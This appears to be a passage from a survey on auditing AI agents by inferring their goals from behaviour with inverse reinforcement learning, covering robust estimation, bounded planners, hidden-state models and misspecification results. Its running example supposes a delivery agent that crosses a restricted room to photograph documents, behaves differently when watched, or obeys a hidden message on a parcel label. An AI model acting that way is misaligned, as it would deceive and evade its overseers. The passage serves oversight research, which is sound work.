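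Ni and Lai limit the harm from false answers by giving less weight to comparisons in unfamiliar situations, where one false answer could move the estimate a long way. They fix each weight before seeing the answer. In simulations with four kinds of attack, the weighted method had lower regret than the same method without weights.

For an auditor, fixing the weights first has an advantage over trimming, which drops observations because they are surprising. If all 100 deliveries offered the same two routes, a crossing would get the same weight as a trip by route B at the same point in the record. But the first few times documents lay open in the room, the situation would be unfamiliar, so the agent's choice would count for less. The method also needs an upper limit on C in advance.

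### Rare faults and rare goals

An estimator that ignores rare episodes also ignores a goal that the agent rarely expresses. Adjusting ε or the prior on γ can't distinguish such a goal from noise, because these settings depend only on how often an episode occurs and how badly it fits the model.

Trimming anomalies can cause large prediction errors when conditions change. Suppose documents lay open in the room on 3 of the 100 days in the audit, and the agent crossed on exactly those days to photograph them. After deployment, documents lie open on 60 days in 100, and the agent crosses 60 times. The fit with 3% trimmed predicts no crossings, and the ordinary Bradley-Terry fit predicts 3. If a server fault had instead caused the crossings and engineers had since repaired it, the trimmed fit would have been exactly right.

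Like slack, robust estimation can still help an auditor find anomalies. An ordinary fit adapts to anomalous episodes, which makes them look less unusual. The grave act on delivery 101 pulled the estimate of β down from 1 to 0.67, which cut the act's own penalty from 20 nats to about 13. A robust fit gives the act little weight, so β stays close to 1, the penalty stays close to 20 nats, and the act is easier to spot.

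In *Sequential Anomaly Detection using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Oh and Iyengar (2019) learned a reward from an agent's past behaviour and used it to judge whether new behaviour followed the normal pattern. Their Bayesian approach also accounts for the uncertainty in each anomaly score. In *Outlier-robust inverse reinforcement learning and reward-based detection of anomalous driving behaviors*, Li, Shehab and colleagues (2022) combined anomaly detection with a form of IRL that resists outliers.

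An auditor who works this way should keep the full log, report the estimate for several values of ε, and include the list of rejected episodes in the findings. For the delivery record, a reader would see from the table of trimmed estimates that the conclusion depends on three trips. The auditor could then check whether those trips coincided with server failures or with something valuable in the room.

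Even so, the auditor would be treating whatever the agent did most often as normal. If the agent took route B only when someone was watching, trimming would delete the only three of the 100 deliveries that reveal its objective.

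## Mistakes and changes of goal as evidence

Giving an odd episode less weight protects the estimate from faults, but it also discards any evidence the episode holds about the objective. Suppose the auditor learns that the delivery agent was using an old floor plan on the three days it took route A. According to that plan, route A had only a 2% chance of entering the restricted room. If the agent loses w units by crossing the room, it expected to lose 0.02w on route A, compared with 1 unit for the extra minute on route B. An optimal agent with that belief takes route A only if w is at most 50. On the other 97 days its plan was correct, and its choice of route B shows that w is at least 1.

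The record now places w between 1 and 50. The upper limit comes from the mistake, which gave information the ordinary deliveries couldn't. Several methods use mistakes as evidence in this way, but each needs a model of how the mistakes happen.

### Biases inferred together with preferences

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, infer an agent's preferences, beliefs and biases together. Their main example of a bias is hyperbolic discounting, which multiplies the value of an outcome at delay d by 1/(1 + kd). With k = 1 and delays in days, $100 today is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth 55, so the agent takes the $100. If both payments are 30 days further away, they are worth 3.23 and 3.44, so the agent plans to wait for the $110, but on the thirtieth day it takes the $100 instead.

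In their gridworld, an agent walks through a neighbourhood with a vegetarian café and two branches of a donut shop. A "naive" agent expects to stick to its plans. It takes the shortest path to the café, but this leads past the more distant donut shop, and the agent goes in there instead. A "sophisticated" agent foresees the temptation and takes a longer path that avoids the shop.

The naive agent's path is inefficient whichever place it prefers, because the other donut shop was closer. A model without time inconsistency can explain the path only by assuming a lot of random noise. An observer who allows for naive planning can infer from the same path that the agent values the café more than the donut shop, since it set out for the café, but not by enough to resist the donuts.

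The inference is ordinary Bayesian updating over a larger set of unknowns. Each hypothesis specifies the agent's type (no discounting, naive or sophisticated), utilities, beliefs, discount rate k and level of choice noise. Evans and colleagues compute the probability of the observed path under each combination on a grid of values.

They then considered an agent that chose the donut shop in two of three episodes and took the long path to the café in the other. Their model gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent prefers the café. A version of the model without time inconsistency inferred a preference for donuts and treated the café visit as noise. When 50 people judged the same three episodes, 54% said that the agent preferred the café. This supports the model only modestly, because the reported 95% interval runs from 47% to 61%, and agreement with people's intuitions doesn't show that the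 model recovers a true preference.

An AI agent trained with a constant discount factor wouldn't reverse its plans in this way, so an auditor can't simply borrow a list of human biases. Learning the planner from data would remove the need for a list, but this has its own difficulties.

### Plans that fail

An agent can also fail because it didn't plan far enough ahead. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, model an agent that plans a little, acts, and then plans again. Each time it plans, it draws a random budget, which is the number of states it will examine before it stops searching. It is more likely to examine states that look close to the goal:

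P(examine state s) ∝ exp(−f(s, goal)/γ)

Here f is the estimated total cost of a plan through s, and γ (not the discount factor) sets how random the search is. When the budget runs out, the agent follows its partial plan to a promising state and searches again from there. With the settings used in most of the tests, the average budget is 38 states.

In one example, an agent in a maze wants a blue gem behind locked doors, and each key works only once. The agent uses its first key on a door that brings it closer to the gem, when it should have collected two other keys first. It can no longer reach the gem, but an observer with this model still infers that the gem was its goal, because a planner with a small budget could easily make that mistake while pursuing it.

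The inference method keeps a collection of guesses, each with a goal and a partial plan. After every action, it extends the plans that have run out, gives more weight to guesses that predicted the action, and replaces guesses that have become very unlikely.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared their method's inferences with the judgements of eight people on ten paths, six of them inefficient or failed. The correlation with people's judgements was 0.89, compared with 0.51 for Bayesian IRL with Boltzmann choice. The Boltzmann model did worse partly because it gives a fairly high probability to an agent undoing its own moves. When the agent turned back to fetch a second key, the model treated this as noise and kept favouring the wrong gem.

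The advantage is less clear when the only aim is to name the right goal. In a simulated computer intrusion with 20 possible goals, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested each method after three quarters of the attack. Their method ranked the true goal first in 87% of cases, while a version of Bayesian IRL that was given the whole attack in advance did so in 100%. However, their method assigned the true goal an average probability of 0.87, compared with 0.53 for Bayesian IRL.

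The bounded-planner model should suit some AI agents well, because their developers set an explicit limit on search that an auditor can look up. But its accuracy depends on whether the agent plans as the model assumes. In the maze, the method identified the right gem out of three 73% of the time when the agent did, and 58% of the time for reinforcement-learning agents that followed Boltzmann choice.

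The method also chooses from a fixed list of goals. If the delivery agent's goal was to photograph documents and the auditor's list included only parcel destinations, the method would treat the crossings as poor planning on the way to one of those destinations.

### False beliefs about the environment

In the floor-plan example, the auditor knew what the agent believed. An auditor without that knowledge cannot separate the agent's belief from its dislike of crossing the room, because only their product affects its choice. If the agent assigns probability p to route A entering the room, and w is its dislike of crossing, it expects to lose pw by taking that route. An agent with w = 50 and p = 0.02 chooses exactly as an agent with w = 1 and p = 1 does.

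Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, estimate an agent's reward together with its own model of how the environment works. They point out that without some restriction, an observer can't separate a truly high reward from falsely optimistic beliefs. Their restriction is a prior that favours agents with accurate beliefs:

log prior = λ · Σ log P̂(s′|s, a) + constant

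P̂ is the agent's model of the environment, and the sum runs over the recorded transitions. λ sets the size of the penalty for a belief that gave a low probability to what happened.

For the three crossings, a belief that entering the room had a probability of 2% receives a penalty of 3λ · ln 50, or 11.7λ nats. Wei and colleagues tried values of λ from 0.001 to 10. At 0.001, the auditor could attribute the crossings to a false belief with almost no penalty. At 0.5 the penalty would be 5.9 nats, and at 10 it would be 117, which practically rules out that explanation.

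In a five-by-five gridworld, the method inferred the reward of an expert travelling to the top right corner. It assigned 43% of its estimated goal probability to that corner when λ was 0.5, and 21% when λ was 0.001. At the lower value, it also inferred that the expert believed in impossible diagonal moves, mostly towards the goal. It therefore attributed part of the expert's behaviour to optimism when the true explanation was the reward.

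On simulated walking and running robots, the two versions of the method outperformed other IRL methods in 6 of 9 settings. For these tests, Wei and colleagues chose a prior that strongly favours accurate beliefs. The results therefore support using the method to train capable robots, but provide little evidence about whether it can detect a false belief. Wei and colleagues leave biased demonstrators to future work.

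An auditor of an AI system may have better evidence about beliefs than an observer of people does. If the delivery agent loads its floor plan from a file, the auditor can read the version it used each day and doesn't need to infer p.

### When a mistake reveals more than optimal behaviour

Optimal choices can hide how strongly an agent prefers one option. An optimal delivery agent always takes route B, whether w is 2 or 200, whereas a Boltzmann agent's rate of crossing depends on w. *Human irrationality* measures this difference by mutual information, or how much a policy reduces uncertainty about the reward. The paper proves that in some problems an optimal policy gives no information about which candidate reward is true, while a Boltzmann agent's exact choice probabilities identify it.

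Systematic biases can have the same effect. The paper simulates each bias by altering one part of the equation that defines the value of an action. For example, an optimistic agent overestimates the chance of good outcomes. In 20 randomly generated environments, every type of bias except one based on loss aversion had at least one setting that led to better inferences than optimal behaviour, if the observer modelled the bias correctly. Many other settings led to worse inferences.

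In a simulated driving task, short-sighted planning can reveal what a driver values. The driver must merge into traffic, and the observer considers four possible rewards that differ in how much weight they give to speed, among other things. Drivers who plan seven steps ahead behave in much the same way under all four. Those who plan only three steps ahead go off the road to overtake if they care enough about speed, and otherwise merge.

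Before seeing any driving, the observer considers four rewards equally likely, so its uncertainty is ln 4, or 1.386 nats. Watching a driver with a seven-step horizon reduces this only to 1.383. Watching a worse driver, with a three-step horizon, is much more informative and reduces it to 0.690. This is almost exactly ln 2, the same as narrowing the four rewards to two equally likely ones.

All of this depends on modelling the mistake correctly. When the observer wrongly assumed Boltzmann choice, the inferences were sometimes worse than ignoring the behaviour and keeping the prior. For the delivery agent with the old floor plan, a Boltzmann fit with β = 1 gives w = 4.48, even if the true value is 40.

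An observer who knew the type of bias but not its strength often made much better inferences than one who assumed Boltzmann choice. Even assuming the wrong kind of short-sightedness was better than assuming none. This suggests that an auditor who suspects bad maps should model them, even without knowing how bad they are.

The agent may also make fewer mistakes over time while it is being observed. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* studies agents whose average loss from mistakes shrinks towards zero, and agents that gradually approach an optimal Boltzmann policy. It proves guarantees for some inference methods and shows that no guarantee is possible in other cases. If an AI agent updates its map after each trip, a crossing on its first day is evidence of something different from a crossing on its hundredth.

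### Failures as a contrast

If someone has already labelled an episode as a failure, an observer can use it to learn what the agent was trying to avoid. Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Failure*, extend maximum-entropy IRL to records that contain both successes and labelled failures. The learned policy should match the average features of the successes and differ from those of the failures. Each feature k gets two reward weights, which the method adds together. It adjusts the first until the policy matches the successes, and sets the second to

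w_k = (average of k under the policy − average of k in the failures) / λ

Suppose the auditor labels the three crossings as failures, and the current policy never enters the room. The average for the feature "crosses the room" is 0 under the policy and 1 in the failures, so its second weight is −1/λ. A feature with the same average in both, such as delivering the parcel, gets a second weight of 0. The method can therefore learn from partial failures, in which only some of what the agent did was wrong.

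"Saves a minute" also gets −1/λ, because every crossing saved a minute. This record alone can't show which of the two features made the crossings failures.

Shiarlis and colleagues tested the method on a telepresence robot that had to approach someone without disturbing other people. They recorded 47 good trajectories with an expert controlling the robot. For safety, they produced 59 failures in a simulator by deliberately running into people, following them or standing too close. They fitted one reward to each set and generated new examples from the two rewards so they could measure performance against a known standard. The method scored substantially better on the expert's reward than IRL trained on successes alone.

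An auditor's main obstacle is knowing which trajectories to label as failures. In this experiment, the researchers knew because they had made those trajectories fail on purpose. If the delivery agent crossed the room to photograph documents, those crossings achieved its goal. An auditor who labelled them as failures would infer from them that the agent was averse to the room, even though they were the only trips on which it wanted to enter.

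### Passing states

The methods above assume that one objective and one kind of planner produced the whole record. A switching model drops this assumption. At every moment the agent is in one of several hidden states, each with its own rule for choosing actions. The usual version is a hidden Markov model, in which the next state depends only on the current one:

P(record) = Σ_z Π_t P(z_t|z_{t−1}) · P(a_t|s_t, z_t)

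Here z_t is the hidden state at time t, and the sum covers every possible sequence of hidden states. In studies of animals, each rule is typically a formula that turns a weighted sum of inputs into a probability, as *Identifying the factors governing internal state switches during nonstationary sensory decision-making* explains. The weights might show that in one state an animal relies on what it sees, while in another it repeats its previous choice. To model changes of goal, the observer can give each state its own reward function instead.

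A temporary fault is then a state that the agent rarely enters and soon leaves. The fault can produce a distinctive pattern of behaviour, such as always taking the shortest path, which a tremble can't represent.

The timing of the three crossings can help reveal such a state. If they were independent errors at a constant rate, they would be equally likely to fall on any of the 161,700 possible sets of three deliveries. Only 98 of those sets are consecutive, so the probability of three crossings in a row would be about 0.06%. An auditor who would have found three crossings within any run of ten deliveries equally striking should count all 3,360 such sets, which raises the probability to about 2.1%.

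A switching model makes the comparison more precise. Suppose the agent always takes route B in its ordinary state and always takes route A in an odd state, and that the three crossings are consecutive and in the middle of the record. In the best fit, the agent enters the odd state after 1 in 96 ordinary deliveries and leaves it after 1 in 3 odd ones. The log-likelihood is −7.5 nats, compared with −13.5 for independent errors, so the record is about 400 times more probable under the switching model. If the crossings had been scattered, the switching model would have scored −13.3, hardly better than independent errors.

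Consecutive crossings are good evidence of a temporary state, but they don't show what that state was. The routing server may have been out of order for three days, or documents may have been lying open in the room for that long. In both cases the agent crosses three times in a row and then stops.

### Lapses in rats, monkeys and mice

Animal researchers have had a similar problem with lapses, the mistakes that animals make at a roughly constant rate even when a task is easy. Researchers long treated lapses as a nuisance caused by inattention or clumsy movement, much as an auditor might treat the crossings as a tremble.

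In *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration*, Pisupati, Chartarifsky-Lynn and colleagues (2021) trained rats to judge whether a one-second series of clicks, flashes or both was faster or slower than 12.5 per second. The rats went right for fast and left for slow, and received water for correct answers. Over 347,537 trials with 17 rats, the lapse rate was 21% for clicks and 17% for flashes, but only 6% for both together. A fixed rate of clumsy movements can't explain these differences.

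The rats might have lapsed less often on trials that combined clicks and flashes because they paid more attention to the combined signal. To test this, Pisupati and colleagues added combined trials in which the flashes were always close to the boundary and gave almost no useful information. These trials should have attracted as much attention as the other combined trials, but the rats lapsed more often on them.

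They then changed the consequences of one choice by increasing the water for a correct move to the right from 24 to 36 microlitres. The possible explanations of lapses predict different results:

| Explanation | Lapses on fast trials | Lapses on slow trials |
|---|---|---|
| Inattention, with guesses that favour the larger reward | fewer | more |
| Clumsy movement at a fixed rate | no change | no change |
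| Exploration of uncertain options | fewer | no change |
| Observed result | fewer | no change |

When they instead reduced the water on the right to 16 microlitres, lapses on fast trials increased and those on slow trials stayed the same. These two experiments each involved only three rats. In a third experiment, with five rats and 34,292 trials, they rewarded the wrong choice on fast trials half the time, and again only lapses on fast trials increased. When a light showed where the water was, the rats chose correctly about 99% of the time, whatever the rewards.

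Pisupati and colleagues conclude that many lapses were exploration, in which the rat tries a less promising action because it is still uncertain of its value. The groups were small, but three changes in reward all had the effect that this explanation predicts. *Tonic exploration governs both flexibility and lapses* provides similar evidence from two monkeys. Across 89 sessions, the monkeys tended to learn more in sessions with more lapses (a correlation of 0.49). If fatigue had caused the lapses, they should have learned less in those sessions.

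An AI agent that is still learning might cross the restricted room for the same reason, to find out how long route A takes. The crossing would be deliberate, but it wouldn't mean the agent wanted anything in the room.

Mouse errors that look like random lapses may instead come from switching between strategies. In *Mice alternate between discrete strategies during perceptual decision-making*, Ashwood, Roy and colleagues (2022) fitted hidden Markov models to the choices of mice and people in similar tasks. The mice had one engaged state, in which they relied heavily on what they saw, and several biased states with frequent errors. Each state lasted for tens to hundreds of trials, and the mice often switched several times in a session. In a talk with the same title, Ashwood said the analysis covered hundreds of thousands of mouse trials and concluded that mice don't lapse at all.

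A constant lapse rate can be an average over such states. If a mouse guessed between two options for a tenth of a session and made no mistakes otherwise, its overall error rate would be 5%, but its chance of a mistake at any moment would be either 50% or zero. Similarly, the delivery agent's 3% could be an average over long periods with no risk of crossing and a short one in which it was certain to cross.

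Finding the states didn't explain why they occur. In Medical Xpress' *Study finds that mice can alternate between different perceptual decision-making strategies* (2022), Ashwood asks whether the disengaged states are a form of exploration or a way to save energy. Measurements other than the choices can help explain the states. *Decision-making dynamics are predicted by arousal and uninstructed movements* reports that arousal and spontaneous movement predicted how mice made decisions. The mice performed a task on a running wheel, with long pauses between trials to bring out everything from drowsiness to high arousal. For the delivery agent, the equivalent measurements might be server load and error messages.

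### The cost of flexibility

A model with enough biases or hidden states can explain any anomaly. If the auditor lets the delivery agent's beliefs change freely from one delivery to the next, they can claim that it has a strong aversion to the restricted room, with w equal to a million. They can then explain 50 crossings as easily as 3, by assuming that each time the agent believed route A had less than a one-in-a-million chance of entering the room.

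Bayesian inference offers some protection, because it gives less weight to an explanation that works only for a narrow range of values. In Evans and colleagues' model, false beliefs and simple preferences scored higher as explanations of the naive and sophisticated paths than time inconsistency, which required the utilities to be finely balanced. But the result depends on the prior. The probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the café rises further if the observer starts out more confident that the agent's choices contain little noise.

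For switching models, researchers usually check whether extra states improve predictions of new data. *Striatal pathways oppositely shift cortical activity along the decision axis* chooses the number of states by fitting the model to about 80% of sessions and testing it on the rest. Researchers can also check whether a different kind of model finds the same states. In *Diurnal rhythms of choice*, two hidden-state models of rat behaviour largely agreed on when the animals were in each state.

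These checks work because the animals enter each state many times. If the delivery agent's three crossings form a single cluster, that cluster can't be in both the fitting data and the test data, so a pattern found in one can't be tested on the other.

The auditor could instead penalise complexity. A common rule, the Bayesian information criterion, subtracts half the logarithm of the number of observations for each estimated quantity, or 2.3 nats for 100 deliveries. The switching model above estimates two quantities, the rates of entering and leaving the odd state, while the independent-error model estimates one. The switching model's advantage of 6.0 nats exceeds the extra penalty of 2.3 nats. However, that model assumed that the agent never crosses in one state and always crosses in the other. If the auditor estimates those two crossing rates from the record as well, the extra penalty rises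 to 6.9 nats, and the criterion favours independent errors. Three crossings in a row are therefore too little evidence for the more flexible model, unless the auditor had a reason to fix those rates in advance, such as knowing that the server always sends the shortest path when it fails.

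## Whether behaviour alone can separate goal from error

Recording more deliveries would show whether the crossings really come in clusters, or whether they become rarer when the detour gets shorter, but it might not show which crossings were errors. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that no amount of behaviour can separate an agent's objective from its mistakes. They show that even an observer who knows exactly how the environment works and what the agent would do in every situation cannot determine the agent's reward.

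An observer who assumes that an agent acts optimally can reduce the ambiguity about its rewards by watching it in more environments. This no longer works if the agent may be irrational.

### Any reward fits any behaviour

The argument begins with the premise that behaviour has two hidden causes. The agent has a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward into a policy π:

p(R) = π

The planner p contains all the agent's competence, biases and slips. The observer sees only the policy π. A pair (p, R) is compatible if it produces π.

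For any policy π and any reward, some planner maps that reward to π. One such planner returns π whatever reward it receives. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward. For example, the delivery agent goes round the restricted room 97 times in 100, but it could still have a reward for being in that room, because some planner would produce the same behaviour from that reward.

The same gap appears in the Bayesian calculation. The likelihood of a policy given a reward is

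P(π|R) = Σ_p P(π|R, p) · P(p)

so the observer needs a prior over planners, P(p), before the record can count for or against any reward. Boltzmann choice with a fixed β is an extreme prior that gives one planner a probability of 1.

This matters most to someone who must act on the inferred reward, such as an engineer building a second robot to serve the same objective. The regret of a policy is how far its return falls short of the best possible under the true reward. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem that Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017: whatever policy the engineer chooses, its regret under some reward is at least half the highest regret possible for any policy under any reward.

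In the delivery problem, if rewards lie between −1 and 1, regret is at most 2, which occurs when the robot takes a route worth −1 and the other is worth 1. An engineer who tossed a coin for each delivery would have an expected regret of at most 1, and no other policy guarantees less. The 97 trips by route B don't lower this bound, because without an assumption about the planner they aren't evidence that B is better.

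### Three degenerate explanations of the record

Most of the planners this proof allows look contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann mainly argue that the usual remedy, preferring simple explanations, fails. They describe three pairs that fit any policy and are about as simple as an explanation of it can be.

The policies are deterministic, but the state can include the agent's history, so it can include the delivery number. Suppose the agent took route A on deliveries 23, 58 and 91, and route B on the rest.

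| Planner | Reward | Implication for the three crossings |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: follows the list of 100 routes whatever the reward | 0 for everything | The agent wanted nothing, then or at any other time |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the listed route on each delivery, 0 for the other | The agent wanted to cross on exactly those three deliveries |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the listed route on each delivery, 0 for the other | The agent wanted to avoid the room on exactly those three, and got every one of its 100 choices wrong |

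All three pairs reproduce the record perfectly. A more sensible pair might combine an objective that penalises lost time, but penalises the room more, with a planner that takes the shortest path when the routing server fails. That pair can't fit the record any better than the other three.

### Why a preference for simplicity doesn't help

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object in a given programming language. Their argument has three steps:

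1. Anyone with a compatible pair can produce the policy by running the planner on the reward. The shortest program for the policy is therefore not much longer than the shortest program for any compatible pair.
2. Anyone with the policy can build a degenerate pair with a few more instructions. The reward in the greedy pair, for example, is "return 1 if this is the action the policy takes, otherwise 0".
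3. So each degenerate pair is at most slightly longer than the simplest compatible pair.

Listing the three crossings in the delivery record takes about 24 bits, equal to the earlier penalty of 16.6 nats. If server failures coincide with all three, a shorter rule can replace the list, "take B unless the server is down". Finding the cause of the crossings shortens the sensible pair and the degenerate pairs by about the same amount, because they can all use this rule.

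Simplicity can't even determine whether the agent likes or dislikes the room. We can reverse the sign of the reward in the sensible pair and use a planner that reverses it again before planning. The new pair describes an agent that enjoys long trips and restricted rooms but always acts as if it hated both. It behaves exactly like the original agent, and the two minus signs add almost nothing to the length of the program.

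Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Including running time does not penalise the indifferent pair, which takes no longer to run than the policy itself. Limiting the complexity of the reward alone favours the indifferent pair, whose reward is always zero, and limiting the complexity of the planner alone favours the greedy one. Requiring the planner and reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs but allow mixtures that use the indifferent pair in some states and the greedy pair in others.

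### Normative assumptions

People often agree about what someone wants and when that person has made a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions beyond simplicity, which they call normative assumptions. These are beliefs about which rewards are likely, or about what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and an observer can't learn them from behaviour alone. One example would be that agents don't choose the worst option every time, which excludes the anti-greedy pair. Another would be that an agent doesn't want something on delivery 23 that it didn't want on delivery 22 unless something relevant has changed, which counts against the greedy pair.

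Every method covered so far relies on assumptions of this kind. Boltzmann choice makes better actions more probable, slack methods select the reward with the smallest total shortfall, and trimming treats most of the data as reliable. The theorem shows that these methods' answers depend on assumptions that the recorded behaviour can't confirm, though it doesn't show that the answers are wrong.

An observer also needs a normative assumption to tell whether someone has changed an agent's goal or overridden it. For example, a hidden message on a parcel label might make the delivery agent cross the room. Armstrong and Mindermann analyse a similar case, in which manipulation replaces a person's usual policy with another. Two planner-reward pairs predict the same crossings by the delivery agent. In one, the agent is rational and its reward included obeying such messages all along. In the other,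 the agent keeps its original reward but the message disables its planner, so crossing the room is a loss by the agent's own standard.

### Weak points in the argument

Kolmogorov complexity depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the one-character program "0" stands for the sensible pair and every other pair needs a very long program. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that the steps for building a degenerate or sign-reversed pair add at most c bits, where c seems intuitively small. This requirement is plausible for ordinary languages, in which the steps take only a few instructions.

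But a few bits can matter, because under the standard simplicity prior each extra bit halves an explanation's probability. A pair that is 10 bits shorter than its rival is therefore 1,024 times as probable. The proof limits how strongly simplicity can favour the sensible pair, but it doesn't show that simplicity favours the degenerate ones. To show that, Armstrong and Mindermann also need any reasonable pair to be much more complex than the simplest compatible one, which they only conjecture.

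They use "reasonable" to mean compatible with human judgements about rationality, and they don't define it formally because a formal definition would probably solve the problem. Their evidence for the conjecture is that human biases are full of detail. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A complete planner would have to specify the size of this effect and explain why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. They add that judgements of rationality vary between cultures, between people, and in the same person over time, and that nobody has found a simple way to get from behaviour to preferences.

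This argument is fairly convincing for people, but less so for a simple AI system. If engineers wrote the delivery agent's route planner in a few hundred lines and gave it a reward with two terms, that program could well be the shortest description of the agent's behaviour. The greedy pair would then have to contain the whole program plus a few instructions, so simplicity would slightly favour the true pair. The sign-reversed pair would still be almost as simple. For a neural network with billions of parameters, nobody has a short planner and reward, so the case is more like that of people.

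Assuming that the observer knows the full policy gives them more information than a real auditor has, so dropping the assumption doesn't solve the inference problem. But the assumption obscures a practical use for simplicity, which can help an auditor choose between possible policies. An auditor who has seen 100 deliveries can't predict the next one from a list of past routes, but can from the rule "B unless the server is down". Simplicity still can't divide the chosen policy into a reward and a planner.

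### The easy goal inference problem

In 2015, Christiano posed a related problem. An observer with unlimited computing power has a table listing what a person would do after any possible sequence of observations, and must find any reasonable approximation of what the person wants. Christiano called this the easy goal inference problem because it removes every difficulty caused by limited data or computation, but he considered it far from solved.

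The argument concerns AI systems that are supposed to make better decisions than the people they learn from. A perfectly accurate model of a person only lets a system imitate that person. To do better, the system has to separate the person's mistakes from the behaviour it should keep, and only the error model contains the information needed to do this. Developers can't choose an error model by the usual test of accuracy, because two error models can predict behaviour equally well but classify different parts of it as mistakes.

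Christiano accepts that simple error models are good enough in narrow domains, such as driving, where people behave almost rationally. He doubts that such models would work for designing a city or running a company. On this view, the delivery agent's objective is much easier to infer than that of an AI system that manages a whole business, because even the developers of the latter may not agree on what counts as a mistake.

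### When the prior decides between noise and intent

A milder version of the problem arises even when the observer has a correct error model. Suppose a command to brake hard has a 5% chance of producing only gentle braking. The log shows that the delivery robot stopped by braking gently twice, when braking hard once would have been enough. Either the robot's objective penalises hard braking, or the robot tried to brake hard and the hardware produced only gentle braking.

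The first explanation, that the agent dislikes hard braking, predicts the log with certainty but needs an extra term in the reward. The second, that the gentle braking was noise, needs no extra term but gives the log only a 5% chance, so the likelihood favours the first by 20 to 1. If the observer's prior makes a reward with the extra term 100 times less probable, the observer will conclude that the gentle braking was noise, at odds of 5 to 1. If the observer expects real objectives to have many terms and applies no penalty for the extra one, the observer will conclude from the same log that the agent braked gently on purpose, at odds of 20 to 1.

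More data helps here, but only because the observer already knows how often the brakes fail. After a second stop of the same kind, the likelihood ratio is 400 to 1, which outweighs even the prior that favoured noise.

### Which mistakes in the model are harmless

Observers usually know something about the planner, and their behavioural model may be roughly right. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out exactly which errors in the model do no harm. Let f be the model the observer assumes, g the process that really produces the behaviour, and R* the agent's true reward. With unlimited data, the observer finds a reward R_h that explains the observed policy:

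f(R_h) = g(R*)

The model f is robust to g if every reward the observer could find in this way is equivalent to the true one. The definition also requires that f works when it is correct, and that g never produces a policy that is impossible under f. Skalse and Abate use two standards of equivalence: the weaker requires the two rewards to have the same optimal policies, and the stricter requires them to rank all policies in the same order.

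| Assumed model | Harmless errors, if only the optimal policies matter | Harmless errors, if the whole ranking matters |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality | none | none, and the model fails even when correct |
| Boltzmann choice | any process that gives every action some probability and makes the best actions the most probable | a wrong β |
| Reward plus a bonus for randomness | no simple description | a wrong weight on the bonus |

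When an agent trembles, the result for Boltzmann choice helps an auditor identify its preferred option but can mislead the auditor about how it values the others. Suppose there is a third route, C, through a busy lobby, and the agent trembles with ε = 6%. It takes B 96% of the time, and A and C 2% each. An observer who assumes Boltzmann choice will correctly infer that B is best, but will also infer that the agent values A and C equally. That may be badly wrong if the agent minds the restricted room far more than the lobby.

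An observer can safely assume Boltzmann choice only if the best action is the most probable one in every state, so the result depends on how the observer defines a state. If the log omits the server's status, a fault that causes three crossings looks like 3% noise, and the observer still identifies the best route. If the log includes the status, the observer sees that the agent always takes route A when the server is down, and would conclude that the agent prefers A in that state. A more detailed log can therefore make the wrong behavioural model more misleading.

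None of the standard models can guarantee the right optimal policies if the observer has the wrong discount factor or transition probabilities. Considering only a smaller set of rewards usually doesn't change this, but it can if this excludes all the rewards that the observer might confuse.

### How small errors become large

In their first paper, Skalse and Abate treat two rewards as either equivalent or not, so a nearly correct reward counts the same as a badly wrong one. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) instead measure the distance between two rewards. They remove the differences in timing and next-state rewards that never affect the ranking of policies, scale each remaining reward to length 1, and take half the distance between the results. A distance of 0 means the two rewards rank all policies in the same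 order, and a distance of 1 means they rank them in the reverse order.

A behavioural model is ε-robust to a given process if the inferred reward is always within ε of the true one. Skalse and Abate prove that a model is ε-robust to all changes in behaviour of size up to δ only if rewards more than ε apart always produce policies more than δ apart. No continuous behavioural model, including Boltzmann choice, meets this condition for any ε below 1, however small δ is. In the worst case, a tiny error in predicted behaviour can therefore lead the observer to infer almost the opposite of the true reward.

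Near-ties show how this can happen. Under Boltzmann choice with β = 1, an agent that values route B 0.01 units above route A takes B 50.25% of the time, while one that values A above B by the same amount takes B 49.75% of the time. An error of half a percentage point is enough to confuse these opposite preferences. In the actual record, an error of that size would move the estimated gap from 3.48 to somewhere between 3.32 and 3.66, leaving B clearly ahead. The theorem is a serious concern for the many near-ties in a large environment, but it gives little reason to doubt a preference as strong as this one.

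Skalse and Abate also prove that arbitrarily small errors in the discount factor can lead to an inferred reward at a distance of 0.5 or more from the true one. For example, a reward might include two extra terms, a bonus of 980 for entering a corridor and a penalty of 1,000 for leaving it one step later. With a discount factor of 0.98, the penalty is worth 980 on entry, so the two terms cancel, and an observer who assumes 0.98 can't distinguish this reward from one without them. But if the agent's real factor is 0.99, the penalty is worth 990 on entry, and the extra terms make the corridor 10 units worse, which is enough to justify a ten-minute detour.

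The same happens with transition probabilities. An observer who thinks two outcomes are equally likely will calculate that a bonus of 1,000 for one and a penalty of 1,000 for the other cancel out. If the first outcome actually has a probability of 51%, the bonus and penalty together add 20 to the expected reward.

Both examples need enormous rewards that almost cancel, and an observer whose prior favours small rewards would rarely choose them. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the candidate rewards might avoid some of their negative results, as long as the true reward remains a candidate. An auditor of an AI system may also know more than an observer of people does. Developers know the discount factor they used in training, and the transitions are exact when a language model only adds tokens to a text. But the trained system may behave as if it had a different discount factor.

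### A more hopeful result, and a dispute about distance

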